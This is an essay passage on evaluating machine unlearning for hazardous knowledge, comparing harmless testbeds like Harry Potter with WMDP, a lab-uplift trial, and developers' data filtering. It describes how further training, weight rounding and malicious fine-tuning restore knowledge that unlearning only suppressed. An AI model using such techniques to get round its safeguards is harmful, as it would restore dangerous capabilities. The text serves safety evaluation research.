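RMU did well on WMDP but poorly on Harry Potter, perhaps because of its settings. This is a reason to doubt that good methods reliably pass the Harry Potter test. If they passed only 70% of the time, a failure would lower confidence in a method only to about 16%.

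The table shows how the result changes with the pass rates when the starting confidence is 20%. The last row describes a stricter test, which few methods pass unless they work on hazardous knowledge.

| Pass rate of methods that work on hazards | Pass rate of methods that don't | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 70% | 60% | 23% | 16% |
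| 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |

RMU shows that a method can score poorly on removing a novel and still score well on WMDP, the standard test for hazardous knowledge. Someone who had tried RMU only on Harry Potter might have dropped it. But RMU doesn't show that a method can fail to remove a novel and still remove hazardous knowledge, because Deeb and Roger could recover much of that knowledge.

A failure is more likely to carry over to other subjects if researchers know its cause and the cause does not depend on the subject. Gradient ascent's runaway loss and RMU's damage to knowledge close to its target are two examples. A failure caused by a badly chosen learning rate or an unsuitable text format is much weaker evidence of what the method would do elsewhere.

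### Do tests carry over better than methods?

There is better support for the conclusion that a test that exposes suppressed knowledge of a novel will probably also expose suppressed hazardous knowledge. The best example is further training, which brought back both forgotten passages of Harry Potter and answers to WMDP questions.

This makes sense if unlearning methods mostly change how a model uses its knowledge. Barez and colleagues write that methods based on fine-tuning typically mask a capability and leave most of the underlying patterns intact. Further training can undo the masking, whether the subject is harmless or dangerous.

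Results from other tests have carried over less well from harmless to hazardous knowledge. Linear probes found much of the Harry Potter knowledge in the WHP model but little of the hazardous knowledge left after RMU. Rounding the weights restored some cybersecurity knowledge in one model but almost no Harry Potter text in another.

Even further training is a good guide only when it recovers knowledge. Someone who had tested gradient ascent only on Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays would have concluded that it removes knowledge, although further training easily recovered real facts.

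Harmless material is most useful for ruling out unlearning methods. If brief training on related text restores a model's knowledge of a novel it was trained to forget, the method probably only suppressed that knowledge, and there is little reason to expect it to work better on weapons knowledge. A method that passes this test still needs to be tested the same way on hazardous material.

### From Harry Potter to WMDP to the laboratory

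Judging safety from a harmless testbed relies on three proxies. The novel stands in for WMDP's public questions, those questions stand in for more sensitive ones, and answering questions stands in for helping someone cause harm. Li and colleagues' check with withheld questions supports the second proxy, but only for biology and RMU.

A chain of proxies can fail even if each step looks reasonable. Suppose that scores on a novel have a correlation of r₁ with scores on WMDP, and that WMDP scores have a correlation of r₂ with real capability. The correlation between the novel and real capability can then be anywhere in the range

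r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If both correlations are 0.6, the correlation between scores on the novel and results in practice lies within 0.36 ± 0.64, or anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Better scores could therefore go with slightly worse results. To rule that out, two equal correlations would each have to be at least about 0.71. Sadhu and colleagues' five methods gave a correlation of only 0.34 for the first step, and nobody has measured the last step for unlearned models.

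The best evidence on the last step comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), a randomized trial of whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 had internet access without language models, and the other 77 had the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which would normally block dangerous requests, were off.

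The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a large disadvantage.

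Language models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after basic pipetting, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

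Hong and colleagues chose these models because they had done well on biology benchmarks. But participants struggled to get accurate help assembling DNA, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. The researchers suggest that beginners may not notice wrong answers or know what to ask next, and that watching someone may be a better way to learn some laboratory skills.

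The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the central tasks. At the much lower rates they observed, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also simplified some tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The models date from mid-2025, and the team warns against using the result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

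Nobody in the trial used an unlearned model, so the trial doesn't measure how much unlearning would reduce the danger. Its results suggest that a WMDP score can't be converted directly into a level of danger. If a model with the hazardous knowledge gives beginners only modest help, unlearning may prevent less harm than we would expect from a large drop in the model's score. Missing knowledge could be a bigger obstacle for people who already have the practical skills, but the trial didn't include them.

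Bogen and colleagues make a similar point with the example of someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule. The model might help by explaining a step the person doesn't understand, or by describing one ordinary chemical reaction. Neither answer would look dangerous on its own. Whether either is dangerous depends on what the person already knows, which a list of questions with fixed answers doesn't measure.

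### The case for shared benchmarks

Shared benchmarks are still useful because a fixed set of questions lets researchers compare methods, repeat each other's results and find mistakes. Barez and colleagues say simple scores are useful, easily standardised measures of progress, but warn that they don't suit situations where people would rely on unlearning for safety.

The public can test an unlearned model much more easily when the material it was meant to forget is harmless. Eldan and Russinovich compared testing an unlearned model to trying to jailbreak it, and most of what researchers know about their model's weaknesses comes from outsiders who tried. A company could not safely invite the public to try to extract weapons knowledge from a model.

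Amazon has used WMDP as one part of a wider assessment. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes it as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and combines it with other automated tests and independent studies of whether the model helps people. This is more cautious than treating a low WMDP score as proof of safety.

The critics' stronger objections concern what people hope unlearning will achieve. Barez and colleagues consider privacy its most promising use, because a request usually concerns specific, identifiable data. They think controlling a capability is much harder, partly because developers may have to revise the target each time they find a new way for the harm to occur. If they are right, TOFU represents privacy requests reasonably well but is a poor model for removing weapons knowledge, even though the same methods are used for both.

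Bogen and colleagues say that researchers should evaluate each method against the specific law or policy it is supposed to serve. By that standard, it is fine to use a novel to test whether a model still copies it. They object to general claims that unlearning makes models safe. They quote the computer scientist Ed Felten, who uses the term "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer" for the hope of building a computer that does everything except one forbidden thing.

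Their argument also limits how much unlearning has to achieve, because neither a change to a model's weights nor any other safeguard inside the model can control what people do with harmless answers. Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning can be useful alongside other measures, and that many people who ask for it really want to suppress certain outputs. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, reliable suppression may be enough for some purposes, and tests of the model's answers are then more relevant than tests of what remains in the weights.

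### What developers say they do

Several large developers describe filtering hazardous material out of the training data in their public documents from 2025 and 2026. Filtering avoids the need to remove the knowledge afterwards, but the developer still has to decide which texts are dangerous.

According to the model card for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in 2025, the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It used the same filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material as for its earlier model GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a study of the same models, adds that OpenAI roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. The study tests the risk by malicious fine-tuning, in which researchers act as attackers and train the model for harmful purposes.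 This method suits a model with public weights much better than a list of questions would.

OpenAI's more recent public summary of training content for GPT-6 Astra is less specific. It says the company filtered the training text for "quality and safety", which doesn't show how much hazardous biology text remained.

In its launch post for Muse Spark, a model released in April 2026, Meta credits the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to data filtering, safety training and guardrails around the model. A refusal doesn't show which of the three was responsible, or whether the model knows the answer. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judges the remaining risk acceptable for use within the Meta AI service, where the guardrails apply.

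In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested such a filter by training pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one with the material that their classifier judged harmful and one without it. They explain that removing harmful information after training can be difficult, and cite Deeb and Roger's work among their reasons.

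Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would earn 25%, this removed a third of the above-chance score:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Filtering caused no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. But the unfiltered model knew little about the hazardous subjects to begin with, and the filtered model kept two-thirds of its above-chance score on them. Chen and colleagues don't say that Anthropic used this filter for its released Claude models. They also leave to future work the question of how much of the missing capability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

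Judged by WMDP scores alone, RMU looks much stronger than filtering, since it removed 86% of Zephyr's above-chance biology score. The models and questions differ, but even a perfect comparison of these scores would not measure filtering's main advantage, its resistance to relearning.

The Anthropic experiment also includes a small example of a proxy failing. Chen and colleagues first compared their classifiers on documents that a language model wrote for the test. The most accurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they tried it as a second check after a smaller classifier. This two-stage filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions. They suspect that the real training documents were too different from the artificial ones.

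Filtering doesn't have to take much computation, however. O'Brien and colleagues first searched for a list of suspicious terms and sent only documents with more than two of them to a classifier. In the main phase of training, about 92% of documents needed no further check, and running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering training data an effective protection against some unwanted capabilities, and says it seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. That makes dangerous biology a more suitable target than a single unwanted behaviour. The report cautions that researchers don't yet fully understand how training data gives rise to a model's capabilities.

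A company could use unlearning without saying so in these documents, because companies choose which parts of their training to describe. But the safety evidence in the documents is directly about hazardous subjects: WMDP scores, malicious fine-tuning, refusals, and studies of whether a model helps people with those subjects.
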